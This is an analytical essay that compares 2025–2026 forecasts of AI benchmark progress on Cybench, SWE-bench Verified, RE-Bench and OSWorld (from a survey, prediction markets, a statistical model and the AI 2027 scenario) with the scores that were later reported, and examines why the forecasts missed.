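Manifold's market of the same name divided the possible results into six ranges. Manifold ended a real-money version of the market early, on 13 February 2025, when it closed all such markets with distant end dates. With seven traders, the probabilities stood as follows:

| Best score at the end of 2025 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 47.5% or less | 12% |
| 50% to 60% | 9% |
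| 62.5% to 72.5% | 17% |
| 75% to 85% | 20% |
| 87.5% to 97.5% | 23% |
| 100% | 19% |

The median of this distribution is about 80%, a couple of percentage points below the outcome. But the traders were very unsure. They gave the correct range a 20% chance, barely more than the 17% it would get if the probability were divided equally among six ranges. The market's logarithmic score is 1.61, compared with 1.79 for the equal division (lower is better).

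The largest crowd was therefore the least accurate and the smallest was the most accurate. This is poor evidence that small groups forecast better. The Metaculus group also expected faster progress than the survey's respondents on the other four benchmarks, but was more accurate on only one of them. Staff of the AI Futures Project similarly did particularly well on Cybench compared with other respondents, but those who published their forecasts did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. A general expectation of fast progress would produce both results without any special insight into cybersecurity.

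### When the record passed 62%

The first widely reported scores above the forecast level of 62% came out at the end of September 2025, about three months early. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, and it scored 76.5% with ten attempts, the most the survey's rules allowed. The next day, CAISI published a comparison of American and Chinese models in which GPT-5 scored 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

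However, GPT-5 had been available since 7 August and could presumably have achieved the same score then. Dating the milestone by the model's release means it came nearly five months early. Dividing the 20-point error by the year's average gain of 3.9 points a month also gives about five months.

Anthropic's earlier models probably did not pass 62%. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1, released in August, did worse with ten attempts than Sonnet 4.5 did with one, so Opus 4.1 scored below about 60% even with ten attempts. Another company's model might have been able to pass 62% earlier without anyone running the test or publishing the result. OpenAI's o3, for example, had no public Cybench score by May 2025, when Binksmith and colleagues reviewed progress on the survey's questions.

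The Metaculus median of 70.3% missed by 12 percentage points and the survey's 62% missed by 20, but their timing errors were the same because GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each passed both levels at once. When scores rise in large jumps, a forecast can be clearly more accurate in percentage points but no more accurate in months.

GPT-5's score may be inflated because the model sometimes found solutions online, where many former competitors have posted them. CAISI reviewed its own test logs and found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task this way. If those were three different tasks with one attempt each, removing them would lower the score by 7.5 points to 66%, which is still above the forecast. CAISI warned that its review could have missed other cases, but the Sonnet 4.5 result gives the same date without relying on GPT-5.

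Other ways of scoring change the timing much more. On Anthropic's single-attempt figures, Sonnet 4.5 scored 60%, just short of the forecast 62%. Opus 4.5 was the first Anthropic model to exceed 62%, in late November, about five weeks before the end of the year. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks potentially dangerous AI abilities, lists a record of 55%, also for Sonnet 4.5, and shows no update for the next six months. Judged by that page, the survey's forecast would have been seven points too high.

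### Two date questions about Claude

All three forecasts above predict a score. Metaculus also has two questions on when an Anthropic model will reach 80% accuracy on Cybench, one for a model on the scale of Claude Opus 4 and the other for a model on the scale of Claude Sonnet 4. Both come from a project on forecasting risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model might become dangerous.

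The published scores suggest that the answer to the Opus question is November 2025, when Opus 4.5 reached 82% on single attempts. This assumes that Opus 4.5 is similar in size to Opus 4, which outsiders cannot easily check because Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes.

The answer to the Sonnet question depends on how many attempts per task are allowed. Sonnet 4.5 passed 80% in September 2025 with 30 attempts per task, but it was 20 points short on single attempts. The first Sonnet model to pass 80% on single attempts seems to be Sonnet 4.6, which scored 96% in figures Anthropic published in April 2026. The choice of attempt limit could move the official date by several months, more than the timing error of many forecasts in the Metaculus tournament.

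### Why the survey's forecast was too low

Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%.

The old figure could account for roughly 6 to 10 of the 20 points. If respondents had started from 45% and added the same 27 points, their median would have been 72%. If they had instead expected AI to close the same share of the remaining gap to 100% (about 42%), their median would have been 68%. The survey's revenue question had a similar flaw.

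Epoch AI suggests two further reasons, based on a few dozen respondents' written explanations. It presents them as guesses, but both can be compared with the published scores.

The first explanation is that respondents focused on how hard the benchmark was instead of extrapolating the trend. The record had doubled from 17.5% to 35% in about four months, or about 4.4 points a month. At that rate, it would have reached 87.5% after another twelve months, 5.5 points above the actual result of 82%. The median forecast of 62% required only 2.25 points a month, about half the recent pace. The record actually rose by 3.9 points a month, close to the earlier rate.

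This comparison supports Epoch AI's explanation, although a line through two points is fragile. The two tests may have used different software around the model, which could account for some of the increase. Dating each score by the model's release instead of the score's publication raises the projection to about 96%, and adding o1's 45% makes the line pass 100% well before the end of the year. A careful forecaster would have preferred an S-shaped curve and still been very unsure of its slope. Even so, the straight line through two points was more accurate than the median forecast of 345 people.

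Long human solving times did not prove to be a lasting barrier for AI models. At the end of 2024, it was reasonable to expect the difficulty of the remaining tasks to slow progress, since most of the benchmark was beyond any model and some tasks had taken the best human teams many hours. Sonnet 4.5 has since solved, in 38 minutes, a task that Anthropic estimates would take a skilled person at least an hour.

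Extrapolation would not have improved every forecast in the survey. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and their forecasts were too high.

Epoch AI's second suggestion is that many respondents thought companies would prefer not to report a high score on a security test, because it would look like evidence of a dangerous model. A forecast of the best published score should then be lower than a forecast of what models could do.

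Anthropic, by contrast, published Cybench scores in its system cards for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and in October 2025 it highlighted a "striking improvement" on the benchmark in an article about helping defenders. In April 2026, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability but still published the model's perfect Cybench score.

OpenAI's behaviour gives the respondents' view a little more support. In early 2025 the company reported that o3 scored 58% on a private set of competition tasks OpenAI had put together, and did not give a Cybench score. It may not have been avoiding scrutiny, since a private test also has the advantage that its answers are not online. But CAISI tested GPT-5 and published the result. A score would stay hidden only if the company and every outside tester with access to the model withheld it.

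The failure to extrapolate therefore looks like much the stronger of the two explanations. Respondents may well have lowered their forecasts because they expected secrecy, but the secrecy mostly did not happen.

### One attempt or ten

The survey and the Manifold market both counted success within ten attempts (pass@10). According to Manifold, the organisers chose this limit because professional teams can usually submit more than one answer, but not an unlimited number. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario published in April 2025, uses the same limit.

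If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a system that succeeds with probability p on one attempt would succeed at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of Cybench tasks on a single attempt and 76.5% when given ten attempts. If it had a 60% chance of solving every task on each independent attempt, ten attempts would have solved 99.99%. The actual gain was smaller because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves some nearly every time and others almost never, so repeated attempts help mainly with the tasks in between.

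The survey's official outcome of 82% matches Opus 4.5's score on single attempts, but the rules allowed ten, so the best score under those rules was probably higher. For Sonnet 4.5, going from one attempt to ten removed about 41% of the failures. The same reduction for Opus 4.5 would have raised the score to about 89% and made the survey's error 27 points. This estimate is rough because repeated attempts may help less on the tasks that a stronger model still fails.

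The number of attempts per task also confused traders. One commenter on Manifold thought that Sonnet 4.5 had solved 30 tasks, enough for the 75% to 85% range. That matches the model's result with 30 attempts, just over 80% of 37 tasks. With ten attempts, the model solved about 28 tasks on average, which falls in the range below unless it could also have solved at least two of the three tasks Anthropic didn't run.

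The software around the model can change the result even when the number of attempts is fixed. Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard* compares nine AI agents on a common system. The top score is 25%, for OpenAI's o3-mini, which is below the 35% the survey gave as the record at the end of 2024.

### Missing tasks and corrected marks

Anthropic never reported a score on all 40 tasks for the models in this comparison. It left out between one and five, citing technical and time constraints. The lowest possible score on the full benchmark assumes that the model would have failed every missing task:

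lowest full score = reported score × tasks run ÷ 40

The highest estimate assumes that the model would have solved all the omitted tasks. Opus 4.6's reported 93% on 37 tasks amounts to about 34.4 solved tasks, or 86% of the full 40. Solving the other three would raise its score to 93.5%.

| Model and date of the figures | Tasks run | Reported score | Possible range on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, ten attempts, October 2025 | 37 | 76.5% | 70.8–78.3% |
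| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 39 | 82% | 80.0–82.5% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 37 | 93% | 86.0–93.5% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 35 | 100% | 87.5–100% |

All of these ranges are above 62%, so the missing tasks do not affect the conclusion that the survey's forecast was too low. The lower ends count every missing task as failed, which is pessimistic, because Anthropic left the tasks out for being difficult to set up and there is no particular reason to think they were also the hardest to solve. Still, the perfect score in April 2026 shows only that the model solved 35 of the 40 tasks, and 90% on the full benchmark would require 36.

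The reported score for a single model also changed between publications. Anthropic reported 82% for Opus 4.5 on 39 tasks in November 2025, then 79% in February 2026 on the 37 tasks it used for Opus 4.6. If those 37 tasks were all among the original 39, removing two that Opus 4.5 solved every time would lower its score only to about 81%, so some other change in the testing or scoring probably contributed.

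The figure changed again in April, this time upwards, after Anthropic found that its grading had rejected some correct answers. Anthropic warned that the corrected numbers might not match earlier ones. An online summary of the new chart, also titled *Cybench*, lists Opus 4.5 at 89% and Opus 4.6 at 100%, both on single attempts at 35 tasks. The February figure of 93% was therefore probably too low, and Opus 4.6 had fully saturated the tasks that Anthropic could run, two months before Mythos Preview did.

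If the corrected figure were the outcome, the AI Digest forecast would have been 27 points too low instead of 20, and the Metaculus forecast 19 points too low instead of 12. The winning range on Manifold would have been 87.5% to 97.5%. But the corrected score covers only 35 tasks, so the score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 78% to 90%.

### What a perfect score hides

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have identical corrected scores but are not equally capable. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83% on CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks based on real software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites benchmarks close to their maximum scores as one reason early comparisons missed a large difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

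CAISI's 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 included a different set of security competition tasks, CTF-Archive-Diamond. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on these tasks, while Opus 4.6, which had saturated the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, scored 46%.

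## A statistical model's dates for three agentic benchmarks

Many respondents to the AI Digest survey seem to have underestimated progress on Cybench because they did not extrapolate the trend. About a month after the survey closed, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published forecasts of when AI agents would reach high scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, using a statistical model that only extrapolates. AI systems have since reached all three levels, so censoring does not affect the comparison. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was accurate to within about a month, but the other two dates were ten and thirteen months too late.

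### From release date to chat rating to score

The first step predicts an AI model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two AI models and choose the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An AI model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. Pimpale and colleagues found that the best ratings had risen in almost a straight line:

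z = cx + d

Here x is the release date, z is the rating, c is the points gained per year and d sets the starting level. The fit includes only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten.

The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score, using an S-shaped curve:

y = σ(gz + h), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−t))

Here y is the score, g sets the curve's steepness, and h sets where it begins to climb. They fitted this curve to all the AI models they had scores for, including weak ones, assuming that models with the same rating get the same score. The curve levels off at 100%, except on RE-Bench, where it levels off at 1.67, their estimate of the highest possible average.

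Putting the first formula into the second gives

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = gcx + (gd + h)

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which the method predicts will rise linearly, by gc each year. The chat rating does not appear in the result, but it helps to estimate the slope, because nearly every frontier model has one and far fewer have scores on a particular agentic benchmark.

A chat rating is a rough guide to how well an AI model works as an agent. In the study's data, GPT-4o mini and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same rating (1274 and 1268). But GPT-4o mini solved 8% of SWE-bench Verified and 5% of Cybench, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27% and 15%.

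### The backtest

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and compares its predictions with known results. Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 AI models, which had scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They calculated the error using only frontier models.

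The researchers compared six methods for predicting an AI model's score. Each starts from either the model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it, and predicts the score directly, through the model's chat rating, or through a summary score that combines its results on several benchmarks.

| Route to the benchmark score | Error, starting from training computation | Error, starting from release date |
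|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the chat rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the summary score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

These are root-mean-square errors, the square root of the average squared error. An error of 0.082 is 8.2 percentage points. The most accurate method predicted the summary score from the release date, then the benchmark score from the summary score. Pimpale and colleagues used the second most accurate method, with an error of 0.095, because some frontier models lacked the benchmark results needed for a summary score. Companies had also mostly stopped publishing how much computation they used.

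With so few frontier models, the difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be chance. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts one or two years ahead. None of the six tests was agentic.

### Low and high elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues tested 17 AI models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with the same simple software, which gave each model a command line, Python and a file editor. Each run could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this software, while the best public system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%.

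They therefore made two forecasts for each of these benchmarks. The low-elicitation forecast uses only their own tests, and the high-elicitation forecast adds results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench they had only METR's scores for eight AI models, so they made a single forecast. They warned that it might be too conservative because METR had not put much effort into elicitation.

### When AI systems reached the three levels

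The table uses the high-elicitation forecasts for the first two benchmarks.

| Level | Forecast date | 95% interval | First reached | Timing error | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 | About 1 month too early | Yes |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026 | 10 months too late | No |
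| RE-Bench, 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | November 2025 | 13 months too late | Yes |

On SWE-bench Verified, the first score above 90% was the 93.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, according to AI Tech Connect's *What the May 2026 board actually says* (2026), but Anthropic had not released that model to the public. In mid-May the best score for a generally available model was still 88.7%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists independent scores of 93% to 97% for four models by July. If only generally available models count, the forecast was up to four months too early, but the actual date was still well inside the interval.

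The Cybench level fell when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran, two months before the interval began.

The RE-Bench date is the least certain. The first published average above 1.0 seems to come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. It gave Gemini 3 Pro sixteen two-hour attempts at each of the other five and scored most tasks by the best attempt. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as Google's previous models on three tasks and about twice as well on the other two.

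Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the average as 1.13, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives it as 1.04. If the average was 1.04, the full score would have been under 1.0 if the two missing tasks averaged below 0.9. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 1.27 in February 2026. If that average covers the same five tasks, the other two would have to average below about 0.3 to bring the full score under 1.0. Even on a cautious reading that dates the milestone to February 2026, it came about ten months before the forecast date.

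METR's own test runs support a date around then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page puts the share of runs that METR marked as successful at 62% for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 97% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's pass mark may not exactly match a score of 1.0.

The forecast's accuracy also depends on what "expert" means. Pimpale and colleagues call 1.0 the expert baseline, but it is the score of a reference solution, and most experts score lower in a working day. Binksmith and colleagues list 0.66 as the median for skilled engineers given eight hours. OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the human median on five tasks by spring 2025. If the forecast were about matching a typical expert, it would therefore be about 20 months too late, and the outcome would fall outside the interval.

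Pimpale and colleagues calculated their intervals by refitting the model to 10,000 random resamples of the data. This accounts for the uncertainty from having few data points, but each refit still assumes that the old trend continues. One miss in three isn't strong evidence that the intervals were too narrow, since three independent 95% intervals would produce at least one miss 14% of the time. The RE-Bench interval spanned nearly eight years, yet the outcome came only three months after the interval's start.

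### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast the scores at the start of 2026.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.04 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The root-mean-square error across the two was 12 points, not much worse than the 9.5 points in the backtest. These curve-fitting forecasts were also very close to the AI Digest medians from several hundred people, which were 88% and 62%. On Cybench, the straight line through two earlier records gave 87.5%, which was more accurate than either forecast.

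On RE-Bench, the survey's median forecast of 1.1 was far better than the statistical model's 0.73. This is partly because respondents were told of a score of 0.6, achieved with many attempts per task, while the highest score in the model's data was 0.51.

Both low-elicitation percentages were much too low. They imply that simple software would still lower an AI model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 33 points in January 2026, but by then elaborate prompting seems to have mattered less. Anthropic found that a prompt urging Opus 4.6 to test its work and use its tools "ideally more than 100 times" raised its score only from 80.8% to 81.4%. However, scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its testing software and raised its token limits in February 2026. The 50-message limit in the 2025 study might also have held back newer AI models.

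### The pace of progress in log-odds

The forecasts are straight lines in log-odds, so they are simplest to compare with the outcomes on that scale. The Cybench record at the end of 2024 was 35%, which is ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = −0.62. The forecast level of 90% is 2.20 in log-odds. Reaching it in two years means a rise of 2.82, or about 1.4 a year.

The actual score of 93% is 2.59 in log-odds, a rise of 3.21 in 14 months, or about 2.7 a year. The odds of solving a task therefore grew nearly sixteenfold a year, compared with the roughly fourfold growth the forecast required. If the starting point is instead the 45% that OpenAI's o1 had already scored, the forecast rise is 1.2 a year and the actual rise is 2.4, so progress was still about twice as fast as forecast.

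The forecast line probably also started too low. The Cybench forecasts of 66% for January 2026 and 90% for December 2026 imply a slope of about 1.7 log-odds a year. Extending that line back to January 2025 gives 27%, eight points below the record at the time. This is probably because the high-elicitation curve used all the results, including the weak ones from the simple software, and so ran below the best of them. By this rough calculation, nearly half of the January 2026 error in log-odds was already present in January 2025.

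RE-Bench scores rose even faster relative to their forecast. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.60 at the end of 2024 with sixteen two-hour attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.04 eleven months later with the same allowance. If the maximum score is 1.67, that is a rise of about 1.2 a year in log-odds, while reaching 1.0 in two years, as forecast, required 0.5 a year. However, the two scores are averages over different numbers of tasks.

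The accuracy of the date for SWE-bench Verified depended heavily on one release, Mythos Preview. For the score to rise from 62.2% at the end of 2024 to 90% in March 2026, its log-odds had to increase by 1.4 a year. By early February, when Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, they had increased at only 0.8 a year. Mythos Preview then added 1.3 in two months. If the log-odds had instead increased at the forecast pace from February, the score would have reached 90% in about August.

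That jump surprised people who followed the benchmark closely. In *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter had expected scores to level off well below 100% and had doubted that 93.9% was possible. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%, which turned out to be reasonable for predicting the recorded scores, despite the benchmark's faulty tasks.

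### Longer reasoning at run time

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts could be too conservative. Most of the AI models in their data had improved through larger training runs, but OpenAI's o1, released in full in December 2024, also gained from reasoning for longer before it answered. The statistical model did not account for further gains of this kind.

The late dates for Cybench and RE-Bench fit this warning, but the January 2026 forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. One explanation is that developers had already put a lot of work into SWE-bench Verified. The best public systems often used extra computation at run time, so the trend already included some of the resulting gains. Much less work had gone into Cybench, as the study noted, and the two January 2026 forecasts for Cybench were only 11 points apart. With less work done, Cybench scores had more room to improve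 later through longer reasoning or better software around the AI model.

Some later tests measured the effect of reasoning directly. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at its lowest effort setting and 65.4% at its highest. The gain of 0.43 in log-odds equals about four months of progress at the pace forecast for Cybench. Reasoning could contribute more than this, because Opus 4.6 can reason before it answers even at low effort.

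Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 on RE-Bench in its Deep Think mode, which reasons for longer. In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, however, Deep Think did not make the same model more capable, even with a large amount of computation. Longer reasoning may explain more of the forecast error on RE-Bench than on Cybench. These tests compare settings of models already trained to reason, so they don't measure how much that training contributed.

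### Newer trend lines

In 2026 Epoch AI combined several cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared new models with a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The Mythos Preview result is for the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. An earlier internal version was much weaker.

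Both gaps are smaller than the ten-month Cybench error, but the test was also easier because Epoch AI compared new models with a recent trend, while Pimpale and colleagues predicted nearly two years ahead.

For SWE-bench Verified, Kaliaperumal fitted a straight line in log-odds to 14 scores from October 2024 to July 2026. The odds of solving a task multiplied by about 5.8 each year, a rise of 1.8 in log-odds, which is somewhat faster than the 1.4 needed to meet the March 2026 forecast. The line accounts for 78% of the variation in the scores. It was fitted after the scores were known, so it is a check on the earlier slope but has not yet been tested as a forecast. The scores also mix companies' own results with independent ones, and sources disagree on the same model's score. Kaliaperumal lists GPT-5.5 at 85.1%, while AI Tech Connect lists it at 88.7%.

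Claude Opus 5 already has the best score in the series, at 97%. At the fitted pace, the best score would pass 99% in less than eight months, and after that the benchmark would be of little use for checking whether the trend was continuing.

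## The dated predictions of the AI 2027 scenario

The statistical model of Pimpale and colleagues predicted that two of its three milestones would arrive about a year later than they did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, gives dates from a team that expected much faster progress than most forecasters did. It is a scenario, a detailed story of one possible future, told month by month from mid-2025 through 2027. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By December 2027, the systems are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

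Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with co-authors including Eli Lifland, who helped run the AI Digest survey, and Scott Alexander, who graded the 2016 survey of researchers. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, scrapped it and wrote it again, with feedback from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that few existing scenarios plausibly traced AI development from start to finish.

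### The predictions for 2025

Much of the scenario is too vague or too safe to score. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a mid-year check, examined a public tracker that gave the scenario "100% accuracy" and found that the items marked correct were obvious, very general or already true in April. The opening chapter contains only two numerical predictions, both for benchmark scores, though later chapters and supplements add others.

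| Prediction | Date in the scenario | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% in August 2025 |
| OSWorld | Mid-2025 | 65% | 61% by the end of September 2025, 70% in October |
| Leading company's valuation | June 2025 | $500 billion | Reached by October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | End of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from using AI | December 2025 | 1.3 times | No direct measurement |

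A speed-up of 1.3 means a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in ten weeks as it would in thirteen without it. AI 2027 predicted that this figure would reach 1.5 in early 2026.

The revenue prediction was the closest. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey for three companies' combined revenue had been lower than what OpenAI reached alone.

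*AI 2027* predicts scores of 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench for early 2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the Cybench prediction with 93%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell just short of the RE-Bench prediction with 1.27. The record on OSWorld was further below the predicted score, at 72.6% at the end of 2025.

### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It estimated a pace of progress for each predicted quantity, where 1 means exactly as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

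AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's valuation reached the predicted level about four months late.

The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Across all 15 predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have averaged only about 53%. The authors preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. They argued that computing power matters less as an indicator because they were mainly uncertain about what a given amount of it can achieve. This is a sensible reason for choosing the less favorable figure.

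How closely progress matched the forecast also depended on which curve it was compared with. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. The coding time horizons METR measured rose at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

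The grade for AI's effect on research is the least reliable, because the authors compared two of their own estimates. They thought AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had first assumed for the start of the scenario, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate for early 2025. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of that time. The low grade therefore reflects both slow progress and a starting figure that was too high.

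The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule. One exception was OpenBrain's lead over its competitors, which they had set at three to nine months. They estimated the real lead at no more than two months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. However, this grade covers different predictions from the earlier one, because they had dropped the benchmark scores predicted for mid-2025, which were reached late, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well. They also acknowledged that the story was wrong about China, which had not merged its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026.

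### Weeks late, or a third slower?

*Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025), an independent check, was more favorable. It took "mid-2025" to mean August and concluded that the predictions had come true "weeks, not months" late.

The two verdicts differ less than they seem to. AI 2027 was published in early April 2025, so a prediction for the end of August was made five months ahead. If it came true at the end of September, progress took six months instead of five, or 83% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for March 2027 would happen nearly five months late.

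The remaining difference comes mostly from SWE-bench Verified. The check used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82%, which was achieved by running several attempts in parallel and choosing between them. The authors used Opus 4.1's single-attempt score of 74.5%. A commenter on the check doubted that parallel attempts should count, since they might cost more than paying a person. The commenter also calculated that, even if they did count, the record had risen 12 points in six months instead of the predicted 15 in five. That is two-thirds of the predicted pace, close to the authors' figure of 65%.

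This self-assessment may be too harsh. The starting figure of 72% looks like OpenAI's best-of-five score for o3. If so, the 2.5-point gain comes from comparing a multiple-attempt score at the start with a single-attempt score at the end. Opus 4.1 scored about 80% with parallel attempts in August, which would make the gain eight points.

But treating 82% as nearly equal to 85% made the check too generous, because the last few points took a long time. The single-attempt record was still 80.9% in late February 2026, and the first score above 85% seems to be Mythos Preview's 93.9% in April. By that measure, the milestone came about seven months later than predicted. In early October, the same commenter had extended the slow gains of summer 2025 in a straight line and expected 85% to take nearly seven more months. That forecast was within about a month of the outcome.

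The check's verdict is better supported on OSWorld. An agent using GPT-5 scored 70% on 3 October, about five weeks after the end of August. However, the agent made ten attempts at each task, and the score is for a revised version of the benchmark that did not exist at the time of the prediction.

These errors are small, but the predictions were for only a few months ahead. Another commenter thought even a hardcore sceptic of the scenario would probably not have missed by much more.

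### The security forecast

AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, written by Romeo Dean, makes separate predictions about hacking. It defines an AI system's hacking horizon as the length of time T such that the system can solve, at no greater cost than a top professional team of five people, half of the hacking tasks that take the team time T.

| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Implied doubling time |
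|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | | 400 hours | 1 month |
| December 2027 | | 200,000 hours | 2 weeks |

Dean derived the horizon from Cybench's first solve times. Competition tasks are unusually well specified, so a system that solves nearly all of them up to a certain length might solve only half of ordinary hacking tasks of similar difficulty. Organisers also choose tasks that can be solved, while a team facing an ordinary task might try about five approaches before one worked, so Dean divided the first solve time by five. Cybench's longest task took the fastest team about 25 hours, so a perfect score corresponds to a horizon of five hours.

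The Cybench forecast for December 2025 was two points below the published result of 82%. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 62%, but that survey closed more than two months before the scenario came out. Dean's forecast covered unreleased models and allowed ten attempts instead of one, so on those terms it was probably somewhat too low.

The forecast for 2026 was clearly too slow. Dean used an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 40% to 80% in a year is an increase of 1.8 in log-odds. At that rate, the score would have reached 93% in August 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached it six months earlier. Mythos Preview got a perfect score in April, eight months before the forecast date, though on only 35 of the 40 tasks. AI was therefore ahead of the scenario in security competitions but behind it in software engineering, a difference that a single measure of overall pace doesn't show.

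The hacking horizon is harder to check. Measuring it directly would require timing top five-person teams on ordinary hacking tasks, while published measurements of task length usually time individual experts. By Dean's conversion, Mythos Preview reached the five-hour level about eight months early, but this only restates its Cybench score in different units. The conversion's division by five is a guess, and dividing by ten would give a horizon of two and a half hours.

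Success on Cybench is also weak evidence about the forecasts for 2027, which Dean based on different reasoning. After Cybench saturates, the horizon depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario assumes that this speed-up rises from 2 times to 1,000 times within a year, and the final jump to 200,000 hours depends almost entirely on that assumption.

### A likely path is not a median

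In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year (the mode) in their forecasts for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Slower progress than the scenario describes therefore doesn't necessarily mean their forecasts were wrong.

In AI 2027, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in about March 2028, which is still earlier than Lifland's median of 2030. If he expected every step to take proportionally longer, his median implies a pace of about 40% or less, and progress in 2025 was faster than he expected. But he may have expected most of the delay in the later steps, in which case the 2025 predictions would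 hardly test his median.

A scenario that takes the most likely outcome at every step also tends to predict milestones too early. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. Adding up the most likely lengths gives ten months, but the average total is 18 months, and the chance of finishing in ten is 0.6%. Commenters on the October check raised this problem. Lifland replied that the authors had not simply chosen the most likely event at every point, because they also wanted the whole path to be plausible.

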